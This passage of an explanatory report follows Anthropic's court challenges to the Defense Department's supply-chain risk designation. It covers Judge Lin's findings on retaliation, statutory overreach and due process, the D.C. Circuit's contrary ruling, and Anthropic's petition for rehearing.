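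Even this dispute included a factual mistake. The department based its case for the designation on a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. In fact, Anthropic has no access to a model once the department has installed it, and can't alter it or shut it down. The government claimed in a sworn statement on March 17 that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, but later dropped the claim.

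Lin calls this "a core misunderstanding" that Anthropic could easily have cleared up if the department had mentioned the concern. Michael and Amodei had been emailing each other since December, but nobody raised the question.

### What Lin decided and what she left alone

On August 27, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave Anthropic a final judgment on most of its claims. Lin decided three main issues.

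The first was that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The First Amendment protects public criticism of the government, including criticism that arises from contract talks. Lin found that Anthropic's criticism was a substantial reason for the measures, and that the government hadn't shown it would have taken them anyway. Anthropic had kept the same two prohibitions for two years while the department praised Claude and gave the company a Top Secret clearance, but the government punished it one day after Amodei's public refusal.

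She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his statutory power. The law he cited, section 3252 of Title 10, lets him exclude a supplier because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering secret acts, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The department had also skipped required steps. It never explained which milder measures it had considered, and Michael, who was negotiating the contract, assessed the risk in place of the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute authorized the order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

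Finally, the government had violated due process by acting without first giving Anthropic notice and a chance to respond.

Anthropic lost parts of its case. Lin rejected its claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had done nothing or had taken only temporary steps.

Lin decided only that the government can't punish a company in these ways for arguing in public about limits on the use of its AI. She did not decide whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, whether surveillance law is out of date, or whether a developer or the military should set those limits. As MeriTalk notes, the department may choose another supplier by lawful means.

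That is still useful for anyone who writes specifications, because deployers depend on developers to tell them what a model does badly. In a brief to the court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open discussion among those best able to understand the technology. A supplier has a strong reason to keep quiet if publicly calling its model unfit for a task could cost it billions of dollars.

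### The other case

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department had used two separate legal designations, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The second relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged it in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

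That court was much more willing to defer to the department. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges described the harm as a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company and were reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. At the May hearing, two of the three judges thought the model's unpredictability might itself justify the department's caution. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

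Anthropic had cited the same unpredictability as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. Unpredictability is an odd reason to penalize the supplier that insisted on this restriction, since the government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. It does support the narrower conclusion that a department may reasonably decline to run opaque software from a supplier it no longer trusts.

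On September 25, the court ruled two to one against Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 act or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. The two courts applied different statutes, so both could be right about Hegseth's statutory powers, but their views of the Constitution are harder to reconcile.

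The September ruling supports keeping Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. It doesn't revive the other measures that Lin blocked, such as the government-wide ban. The court didn't decide who should set limits on a model's use, but its ruling increases a developer's risk in bargaining over them. Under Lin's reasoning, a developer that insists on a restriction risks losing the customer, while under the D.C. Circuit's it also risks losing work with the customer's other suppliers.

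On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit.
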